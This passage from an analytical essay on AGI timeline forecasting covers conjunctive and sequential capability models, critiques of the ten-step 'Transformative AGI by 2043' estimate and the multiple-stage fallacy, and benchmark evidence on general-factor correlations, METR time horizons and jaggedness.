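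The two-component version works the same way. There is a 56% chance that one component is missing at the end of 2020 and a 44% chance that both are. AGI has an 8.9% chance of arriving by 2036 if one is missing and a 0.8% chance if both are, which gives a weighted average of 5.4%. A forecaster who learns that only one is missing should raise that estimate by more than half, and one who learns that both are missing should cut it to about a seventh.

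Davidson deliberately leaves this discovery out of his main forecast. His isolated forecaster cannot know which components exist, and he considers any count of the missing ones a controversial judgment about current systems. That restriction is fair for a starting point, but the count can change the answer by a factor of ten or a hundred, far more than the factor of one to two that he allows for the conjunctive model. The evidence he sets aside matters much more if AGI requires several capabilities than if it is a single goal.

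He mentions that a forecaster could also get a low figure by supposing that researchers have been working on the missing components for only five years or so. He thinks this may be more plausible, but it would not lower the forecast by itself, because under his rule a shorter record of failure makes each component look easier. With Laplace's first-trial probability, three components that had failed for only five years by the end of 2020 would have a 38% chance of all arriving by 2036. The forecaster would need a separate reason to think that new components are hard in order to predict that they will take a long time.

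### One step after another

In the conjunctive model, researchers can work on every component at once. Davidson also looks briefly at a sequential model, in which they must finish one step before starting the next. Each step has its own unknown difficulty and its own update rule, the difficulties are independent, and at most one step can succeed per trial. No simple formula gives the result, so he ran simulations.

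AGI arrives later if its components must be developed one after another rather than in parallel, because the waits add up. If each component has an exponential wait with a median of 50 years, its average wait is 72 years. Ten components developed in sequence take 721 years on average. If researchers can work on all ten at once, the last arrives after 211 years on average.

When Davidson fixes the chance of success in the first 100 years, the yearly chance of AGI stays low for longer in the sequential model than in the conjunctive one, then rises further. With ten steps, it overtakes the yearly chance in his single-goal model after about 50 years and stays within a factor of about two of it from then on. Again, the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, so there may be only one.

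He would reject a version that kept the chance of AGI low for too long. He thinks it would have been unreasonable in 1956 to claim that AGI needed so many steps that nobody could finish them by 2020. Someone who did claim this could justify a very low forecast for 2036, but the forecast would be low because of that claim.

If several steps are known to remain, having to complete them in order makes early completion even less likely. Suppose three are left, each with a median of 50 years and therefore a 12.9% chance of arriving within ten years of the start of work on it. Working on all three at once gives a 0.2% chance of finishing within ten years. If each must wait for the one before, the chance is about 0.04%. A forecaster who believes in a strict sequence should therefore be even more interested in how far along researchers are.

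### When one advance settles several components

The drop from 20% to 0.8% comes from multiplying the components' probabilities, which is valid only if the components are independent. Davidson admits that independence is fairly unrealistic, but he needs only two components to be approximately independent to prefer a conjunctive model to a single goal. The very low forecasts require every missing component to be independent of the others.

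Suppose again that three components remain and that each has a 12.9% chance of arriving in the next ten years. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.129 × 0.129 × 0.129, or 0.2%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that they are really one problem, so that a single advance would settle all three. In that case the chance of getting them all is 12.9%, the same as for one. Otherwise it is still 0.2%. The joint chance is the average of the two:

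0.5 × 12.9% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 6.6%

Each component has the same chance as before. The forecast is about thirty times higher only because the belief about how the components are related has changed. Even a 10% chance of a shared advance would raise the forecast from 0.2% to 1.5%.

The number of missing components also matters much less if one shared advance, such as general learning ability, might supply them all. With ten missing components instead of three, the joint chance falls only from 6.6% to 6.5%, even though the independent half of the calculation contributes almost nothing. If all ten components were independent, the chance would be about one in a billion.

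Dependence between the components can raise the chance of getting all of them, but never above the chance of getting the least likely one. If one of the three had only a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten years, AGI would have at most a 1% chance too. Dependence can also make AGI less likely. If the components compete for the same researchers or computing power, progress on one could delay another, and the chance of getting all three could fall below the product of their individual chances.

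Components can be related even if no single advance would settle them all, because success at some may be evidence that the rest are easier than they looked. Davidson's independence assumption rules this out, and he shows how extreme the assumption is with an example in which AGI has 1,000 components and researchers have completed 997 of them. His model bases its estimate for the last three only on the 60-odd years of failure at each, ignoring the 997 successes. It therefore gives the same 0.8% chance of AGI by 2036 as if AGI had never had more than three components.

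At the other extreme, a forecaster could assume that all 1,000 components have the same unknown difficulty. If 997 arrived in 64 years, the number still missing has halved about every 7.6 years. At that rate, the last three have a 45% chance of all arriving in the next 16 years. This is too optimistic if the remaining components are unusually hard, which may be why they are the ones left. But a forecast of 0.8% is too pessimistic if the successes are any evidence of how hard the remaining components are. The true relationship must lie somewhere between these two extremes, and the model does not determine where.

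The total number of components is therefore a poor guide to the date. Two forecasters can agree on a list of 100 capabilities but disagree widely about the chance of AGI within ten years. If each missing component has a 12.9% chance of arriving in that time, a forecaster who thinks one is left should say 12.9%, while one who thinks three independent components are left should say 0.2%. If the second forecaster becomes 90% confident that one advance would provide all three, their forecast should rise to 11.7%. The number of components left and how closely they depend on one another matter more to these forecasts than whether the components belong in the same reference class as past milestones.

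## Do long lists of requirements make AGI look too distant?

If AGI still needs three independent components, it is very unlikely to arrive within ten years. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply the probabilities of ten requirements and get 0.4%. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%. Both authors say the result surprised them.

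The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean that the systems must be working on a large scale by 2043, and they set human cost at $25 an hour. They call this "transformative AGI".

Each probability below assumes success at every step above it, so the multiplication is valid even if the steps are related.

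| Step | Kind | Chance by 2043 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | Capability | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | Capability | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | Cost | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | Capability | 60% | 2.3% |
| Mass production of chips and power | Production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | Disruption | 70% | 0.74% |
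| No delay caused by AI itself | Disruption | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | Disruption | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | Disruption | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depression | Disruption | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities for the three capability steps multiply to 14%, those for cost and production to 7%, and those for avoiding the five kinds of disruption to 38%. Much of the pessimism therefore comes from doubts about making AGI cheap and plentiful. A system that could do virtually any cognitive task at human cost would count as AGI even without robots or millions of copies. Leaving out the robot and production steps raises the total to 1.4%.

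### How the authors chose the main numbers

The 60% estimate for algorithms is based on slow progress on tasks that look much easier than AGI. The OpenWorm project, for example, had a map of all 302 neurons in a tiny worm, but after a decade its simulated worms still could not crawl or eat. The paper also collects 31 predictions about self-driving cars, grading 27 as overoptimistic and leaving four open.

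They put the probability of fast learning at only 40% because people need 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work, largely by trying things one after another. An AI chef that adjusts the recipe after each soufflé can't bake a hundred soufflés faster than a human chef. If AGI appeared in the late 2030s and took as long to train, it would miss the deadline.

The lowest figure, 16%, is for cost. The authors estimate that a human brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. Matching that on the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the cost must fall about 100,000-fold. They expect better chips to provide a factor of 10 to 100. Software would have to provide the rest by doing a person's work with at most a thousandth of the brain's computing. Since nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, they spread their probability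 evenly over ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more.

They then calculate the hourly cost for every combination of chip progress and computing need. Some combinations, with a total probability of nearly 10%, come out at exactly $25 an hour, and the authors count them as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the probability of this step to about 25% and the overall probability to about 0.6%.

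### Which steps look different in 2026

By October 2026, none of the ten steps had clearly succeeded or failed, but some of the evidence behind them was out of date. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The paper also listed planning, reflection and search among GPT-4's weaknesses, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, partly by having them attempt many mathematics and programming problems in parallel while a computer checks the answers. Models can learn some skills quickly this way, but the method is much harder to use when checking an answer requires acting in the real world.

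The cost estimate has proved too pessimistic for tasks that AI can already do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves note that GPT-4 read and wrote faster and more cheaply than any human. The price of that level of performance has since fallen more than tenfold. These tasks clearly take far less computing power than the authors estimate the brain uses. The cost of tasks that AI can't yet do remains unknown.

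The authors also underestimated how fast spending on AI would grow. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been rising by about 50% a year, and they thought it aggressive to assume this would continue. It has since grown much faster. But their production target is still distant. They estimate that to do 10% of the world's work, AI would need between 300,000 and 30 million silicon wafers of much better chips than those of 2023, plus whatever training requires. Factories made about 2 million of the most advanced wafers in 2022. The robot step is also unresolved, since they think AI would need about 40 million capable robots a year to do that much work.

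No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since the paper appeared. If these risks are constant over time, that raises the chance of avoiding all three until 2043 from 60% to about 65%. The increase may be smaller, because the authors expect the risk of war to grow as AGI gets closer.

Someone using the same framework in 2026 might choose 80% for algorithms, 80% for learning and 50% for cost, and leave out robots and mass production. With 65% for avoiding war, pandemic and depression, and the paper's figures for regulation and AI-caused delay, the result is 13%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they give a forecast more than thirty times as high as the paper's, even though none of the remaining steps is assumed to be certain.

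### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of such lists the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account and defends the use of such lists.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. He gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. But if Trump had already won five stages, the assumptions behind the original 50% would probably have been wrong. If his chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his overall chance would have been 14%.

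This mistake is hard to avoid even when you know about it. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Someone who assumes that researchers have invented AGI algorithms, for example, should also imagine what else those researchers have learned, how much money they can raise and what their systems can already do.

He also says that people forget alternative routes, so they treat a step as necessary when it isn't. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. The ten probabilities in the AGI forecast have a geometric mean of 58%. If it were 80%, the overall probability would rise from 0.4% to 11%.

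Kaufman's example is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's list of the ways it could fail "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replies that he did make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he could see only one plausible route to revival. He accepts that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, so he thinks people should trust such forecasts less. But he still prefers them to guessing the overall probability directly, because listing the steps helps counter the kind of overoptimism that Kahneman's textbook team showed.

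Kaufman points out that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers. But businesses can measure how many people get past each stage, while nobody can measure how often civilisations get from AGI algorithms to affordable AGI. The method's success in business is therefore only weak evidence that it works for AGI.

Listing many possible routes to AGI can lead to the opposite mistake of making it look too likely, as the title of *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. If someone lists ten routes and gives each a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%, provided the routes are independent. If most of the routes depend on the same unsolved problem, that number is much too high.

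### Do the authors commit it?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the fallacy, including Silver's mistake, and admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low number. They say they avoided the usual errors by describing the steps generally enough to cover many routes and by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For instance, they assume that people in a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. But they also assume that countries in that world would be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it, so conditioning on the earlier successes lowers some of their figures.

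As a further check, they apply the framework to 2100 and get 41%. This rebuts the objection that the framework can only produce tiny probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the 2043 figures are right.

The production step shows how hard it is to condition each step on the earlier ones. This step assumes that AGI already costs less than $25 an hour, so it can't use enormous numbers of chips per worker. Yet the authors give a 2 in 7 chance that it will need a billion wafers or more, which would make success almost impossible. Their upper estimate for running the systems is 30 million wafers, and only the top of their range for training reaches a billion. Removing the billion-wafer cases raises the step's probability from 46% to 64%.

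One critic questioned what the 60% for algorithms meant, since later steps cover learning speed and cost. Sanders answered that it was the chance that, by 2043, algorithms could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. But if "realistic" already rules out the slowest and most expensive algorithms, that should make the later steps easier to pass.

The same critic argued that slow learning should not be a serious obstacle, because developers can run tens of thousands of copies of a system in parallel and the copies would only need to cut the learning time about tenfold. Sanders thought real-world experience would still be a bottleneck. Self-driving cars can practise for billions of miles in simulation, but simulations are imperfect and companies have to pay people to supervise cars on real roads. He found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming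 instructor by practising on thousands of children at once. But he accepted that an AI might first become excellent at AI research and then transfer what it learned to other tasks, and he was open to a higher figure.

The critic's broader objection was that doing well in one area can make up for doing badly in another. Suppose five independent quantities each have a 50% chance of being above average. There is a 3% chance that all five are above average, but if they follow bell curves, there is a 50% chance that their total is. Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. This accounts for the steps being related, but if AGI only needs the total to be high enough, no single step is a requirement and the list is wrong. The paper does allow such trade-offs within the cost step, where better software can make up for slower progress in chips.

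### When can AI do without a missing capability?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. In a weak-link model, the worst input limits the output. An O-ring model multiplies the inputs, so a serious failure in any one ruins the output. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

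Suppose a job uses three capabilities, and an AI system is 90% reliable at two of them and 10% reliable at the third. How well it does the job depends on which model is right.

| | Substitutes (average) | O-ring (product) | Weak link (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 90%, 90% and 10% | 63% | 8% | 10% |
| Weakest improves to 50% | 77% | 41% | 50% |
| One of the strongest improves to 100% | 67% | 9% | 10% |

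If the capabilities are substitutes, the system does fairly well despite its weakness, but if they are complements, improving its strengths hardly helps. Economists can also represent cases between the average and the minimum by raising each input to a power *r*, taking the average, and raising the result to the power 1/*r*. With *r* = 1 this gives the simple average of 63%, and with *r* = −1 it gives 25%. As *r* becomes more negative, the result approaches the weakest capability's 10%.

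Whether one capability can substitute for another depends partly on the task. An AI that learns slowly can still do well at a common legal question if its developers trained it on thousands of similar ones. The same training helps much less with a new client whose business resembles nothing in the data. An AI can also do without some human abilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a call-centre worker has to keep a visual system and a sense of smell running during a call, while an AI would need neither.

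People can make up for a missing capability as well. A programmer who checks an AI's code can make the AI useful long before it is reliable. But a system that still needs the programmer has not done the task by itself, so AI that depends on this kind of help may transform an industry without being AGI.

AI could also close the gap by helping researchers invent what is missing. The authors doubt that this would speed things up much before transformative AGI exists. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped engineers design better computers, but growth did not explode in either case. This argument also relies on a reference class, and it is weaker if AI can take over research, which steam engines could not do. The authors' point about physical limits is harder to dismiss, since even a brilliant AI would need time to build factories and power plants.

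### How many hard obstacles can there be?

Evolution produced general intelligence by blind trial and error, and fitted it into a human skull. Some people conclude that there can't be many hard, independent obstacles to AGI, because such a crude process had to overcome all of them. If evolution had a 1 in 10 chance of overcoming each obstacle in the time available, its chance of overcoming six would have been one in a million.

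The argument is weaker than it looks, because people exist to think about it only where evolution produced intelligence. We would see that success on our own planet even if evolution had failed on nearly every other one. So human intelligence proves that the obstacles can be overcome, but not that overcoming them was likely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that the genome contains only billions of bits, with a lot of repetition, and they doubt that it could store the results of a vast amount of earlier learning. This suggests that the basic design for a general learner is fairly short, though a short design can still be hard to find.

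The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that important obstacles remain. He agrees that people will need far less time than evolution to create AGI, but he rejects the description of evolution as brute force. Evolution varied many parts of the design at once, and researchers who imitate it with fewer resources might leave out what mattered.

He thinks current AI still cannot understand new things deeply from little data or form new concepts. He compares language models to search engines. A search engine can display an excellent poem, and if you forgot that a person had written it, you might think computers had learned to write poetry. Similarly, a language model's answers may reflect understanding that people had already put into its training data. He would expect AGI much sooner if a model began producing new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate.

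Benson-Tilsen's critics reply that most discoveries combine existing ideas, and that an AI that used existing concepts very well might improve AI research enough to find whatever is missing. AI systems have since proved theorems that no human had proved, which somewhat supports the critics' view. A new proof doesn't necessarily contain a new concept, though, and Benson-Tilsen has allowed that AI might form some concepts while keeping his overall view. He considers AGI more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027, partly because he expects more researchers to work on the missing ideas if larger models stop bringing large improvements.

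## Do AI capabilities arrive together or one at a time?

If AGI still needs several capabilities, its chance of arriving soon depends heavily on how closely AI's abilities are linked. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which suggests the links are strong. But AI has reached human level at different tasks many years apart.

### How researchers look for a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) write that this factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation among people.

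Researchers can look for the same thing in AI by treating language models as the test-takers. They make a table with one row per model and one column per test, and rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. This sum is the first component in principal component analysis, and the fraction of the variation it captures is its share of the variance. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside variation specific to a single test.

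If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With five tests and a correlation of 0.71, for example, the share is 77%. With no correlation, it is still 20%, because each test makes up a fifth of the total. A high share is therefore less impressive when a study uses only a few tests.

### What the studies found

The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Ilić and Gignac cut a list of 3,862 models to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates, and found a general factor across 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026)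 gives that factor's share as 65.6%. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found an even larger first component using 77 models and eight tests.

These results are more similar than they look. The 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues used had an average correlation of 0.56, so a single component would have captured at least 58% of the variance. Their method instead spreads the shared variation over several factors and lets those factors correlate.

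Two studies from 2026 again find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across ten widely used tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that one factor explains a larger share of the variance than in any of the other studies, but the analysis covers only 19 models and five tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
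|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for one, about 97% for three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for one |

A much larger data set doesn't settle the number of factors. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three factors to 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions, and uses three because that gave stable results. The factors largely follow which benchmark (standard test) a question came from. This may be because the benchmarks measure different abilities, or because questions from the same benchmark share a format. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a model that gives each question a general factor and a separate factor for its benchmark, which would show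 how much each benchmark adds beyond general ability. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to tests and models that are not diverse enough.

One likely cause of the general factor is computing power. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built in the same way, the first component rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in training. More computing power seems to improve nearly everything at once. Other changes may not, since in the data that Burnell and colleagues analysed, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling.

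### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index with one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predict the model's score as

σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Since every benchmark has its own difficulty, two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

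They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The average *R*² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25. An *R*² of 1 would be perfect prediction, and it is a different measure from the shares in the table. The method assumes a single dimension, but Ho and colleagues say that capabilities can't really be described by one number. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

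Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same kind of data, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures only about half the variance. The second, which is barely distinguishable from noise, separates models that are good at working through computer tasks but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest. Claude models score highest on it, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

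The same article offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on many unrelated tasks, and raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters to forecasters because in a contingent world an ability that nobody pays for would not improve with the rest. Epoch AI treats the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding doesn't seem to have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

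### Why the general factor may look too strong

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a study that covers several years will find high correlations even between abilities with little else in common. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates pushes this figure up. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each test's scores, models that were good for their date at one test still tended to be good for their date at others, but the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

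He also split the models by release date and analyzed their scores on four tests. The first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 80% among those from the next six months. It captured 64% among later models, but there were only four, too few to confirm that the general factor had weakened. Older tests also stop separating models once nearly all score close to the maximum.

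The choice of tests is a more serious problem. Suppose AGI needs ten abilities. Models can partly do five of them, and scores on any two of those five have a correlation of 0.8. Every model scores zero on the other five, so those scores don't differ between models. A researcher who leaves those tests out will find that the first principal component explains 84% of the variance. If models later make progress on the other five, and those scores are unrelated to each other and to the first five, the first component will explain only 42% of the variance across all ten.

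Researchers also drop tests that nearly every model passes. The remaining tests cover abilities that models are acquiring at about the same time, so they are a poor sample for judging whether abilities in general arrive together. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the top models do badly attract more attention, which may create some bias in the opposite direction.

### How far apart are different kinds of task?

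METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
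| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving, with Tesla's driver-assistance system | No comparable figure | About 20 months |

These levels are now out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a time horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR still calls AI capabilities "jagged" and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

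Driving is the only physical task for which METR gives a growth rate, and the evidence is thin. It comes from how far Tesla drivers travelled before they had to take over, and METR thinks Waymo's driverless cars are probably far ahead of Tesla's. Still, at one doubling every 20 months, a hundredfold improvement takes 11 years, compared with a little over two years at one doubling every four months. AGI doesn't require robots, but driving is relevant because much of it is perception and judgment.

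METR didn't find a field in which progress had clearly stalled. But it could study only fields with benchmarks, and it suspects that people create benchmarks where they expect progress soon. The two most common well-paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. METR points out that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills to be automated, which it knows least about.

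Older AI systems mastered tasks years apart, even when the tasks looked alike. Computers became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Each game needed its own program, whereas one language model can now write code, solve mathematics problems and answer legal questions. Abilities that share a model probably depend on one another more than the abilities to play those games did.

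### Half the time is not enough

The 50% horizon makes human level look closer than it is, because most jobs require a worker to finish more than half of their tasks. METR's method can also be used to estimate horizons for higher success rates. It assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor every time a task doubles in length, typically about 1.8 on METR's software tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which a model reaches on tasks about one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. For 99%, the tasks must be about 1/200 as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

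The delay this causes depends on how fast horizons grow. If they double every four months, a model's 80% horizon reaches any given length nine months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about two and a half years after. If they double every 20 months, the delays are about four and thirteen years. Two abilities with the same 50% horizon today could therefore reach 99% reliability on tasks of that length ten years apart.

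The 99% figures are rough because they depend on the curve's shape far from most of the data. METR mentions an alternative in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then be a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends reporting how success varies with task length, repeated attempts and time limits instead of a single horizon. Those results would show directly which curve is right.

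### Jaggedness in 2026

Jaggedness is very uneven ability across tasks that humans find similarly hard. Epoch AI reports that people succeeded at simple computer tasks about 73% of the time, in a median of under two minutes, while the best AI systems of 2025 succeeded a little over 40% of the time. It contrasts this with finding information in long texts, which AI can do in moments but which might take a person days.

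*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other forms of jaggedness that researchers have reported. Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on a particular test, more reasoning can lower accuracy, and performance can collapse as a problem gets more complex. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in wording or formatting can turn a success into a failure. A model can therefore score very well on average and still be hard to use, because people can't tell where it will fail.

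All of this is consistent with the general factor, which describes which models are better than others. A model can be the best at two tasks while being far above human level at one and far below it at the other. Many models have answered graduate-level science questions that most people can only guess at, but failed visual puzzles that most people solve easily.

### Rising in step but arriving years apart

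In a made-up example, developers release one leading model every two years and test it on three abilities. Human level is 100 on each scale, and each ability keeps improving at its past rate.

| Ability | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | Reaches human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 90 | 2028 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 2040 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 30 | 2054 |

Every pair of abilities has a correlation of 1 across these models, so a single factor explains all the variance. Yet A and B reach human level 12 years apart only because they started at different points, and C takes another 14 years because it improves half as fast as B.

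The general factor doesn't reflect these gaps because of how researchers calculate it. They rescale every test to have the same average, which removes the difference between A and B, and the same spread, which removes the difference between B and C. They also don't use human-level performance in the calculation. So even if test scores produced a perfect general factor, the capabilities could still arrive decades apart.

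Sometimes the gaps are small. In 2025, the time horizon for computer use was roughly 50 times shorter than for software, but at a doubling every four months, that is a lag of only about two years. METR gives the same estimate. Gaps on an index are harder to convert into years because modelling assumptions determine the size of each step on the scale, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out.

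The dates can also be closely linked without being close together. Suppose that from 2026 A and B both improve at the same unknown rate of 2.5, 5 or 10 points a year. A then arrives in 2030, 2028 or 2027, and B in 2054, 2040 or 2033. A's date determines B's, but the two are always at least six years apart. A is certain to arrive by 2036. If the three rates are equally likely, B has only a one in three chance of arriving by then, and so does AGI that needs both.

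A strong general factor is a good reason not to estimate the chance of AGI by multiplying the chances of its components as if they were unrelated. But it gives no reason to expect AGI when the leading abilities reach human level, because AGI also needs the abilities that are furthest behind.

### How much dependence does the evidence allow?

Forecasters need to know how closely the arrival dates of different capabilities are correlated, but nobody has measured this. Most of the capabilities AGI needs have not arrived, so there are few dates to compare. The best indirect evidence is whether different abilities speed up at the same time. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' growth rate on their capability scale nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They think a forecast made in September 2024 would have been too low because of reasoning models, which developers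 train to work through a problem before answering. METR's software horizons also seem to have begun growing faster in 2024. A change in training methods that improves many abilities at once would bring many arrival dates forward together.

Correlations between benchmark scores are a rough guide to how strongly the arrival dates of different abilities might be linked. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Krakauer finds an average of 0.71 after removing the time trend, but 0.43 among his four most recent models. If arrival dates are about as closely linked as scores, which is a large assumption, correlations between 0.4 and 0.7 are reasonable for abilities that models already partly have.

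The next table varies the correlation between the arrival dates of three missing components, each with a 12.9% chance of arriving within ten years. A correlation of 0 means the dates are independent, and 1 means the components always come early or late together. For values in between, the calculation assumes the dates are related in the same way as jointly normal variables.

| Correlation between arrival dates | Chance that all three arrive within ten years |
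|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 12.9% |

Correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between the three components make AGI 8 to 20 times as likely as it would be if they were independent, but at most a third as likely as it would be if one advance supplied all three. In the formula that mixes these two extremes, these correlations correspond to a chance of roughly 12 to 33% that a single advance would settle all three components.

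It is hard to argue that abilities such as coding, mathematics and answering science questions arrive independently, because the same models have improved at all of them, often at similar rates. The evidence is consistent with a correlation of 0.9 among these abilities. There is much less evidence about management, nursing or anything else without a good benchmark, and the correlation could be near 0 for an ability that current training doesn't improve.

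The correlation also matters less when one component is far behind the others. If two components each have a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and the third has a 2% chance, the chance of AGI is 0.3% if they are independent and at most 2% if they are correlated, about a sixfold increase. If all three have a 12.9% chance, correlation can raise the chance of AGI up to sixtyfold, from 0.2% to 12.9%.

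## What has happened to tests of AGI made up of several tasks?

Some people define AGI as a system that can do every task, or has every ability, on a list. These definitions let us check whether the item AI takes longest to master determines when AGI arrives. The oldest lists are now more than six years old, which is long enough to see which tasks AI mastered first and whether the remaining ones are hard or just oddly worded.

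### Four tasks for "weakly general AI"

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict when an AI system would pass a test made up of several tasks. An early version, titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system that could do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person.

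| Task | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Nearly met in 2025 |
| Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Met in substance by about 2023 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Met in substance in 2023 |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Apparently open |

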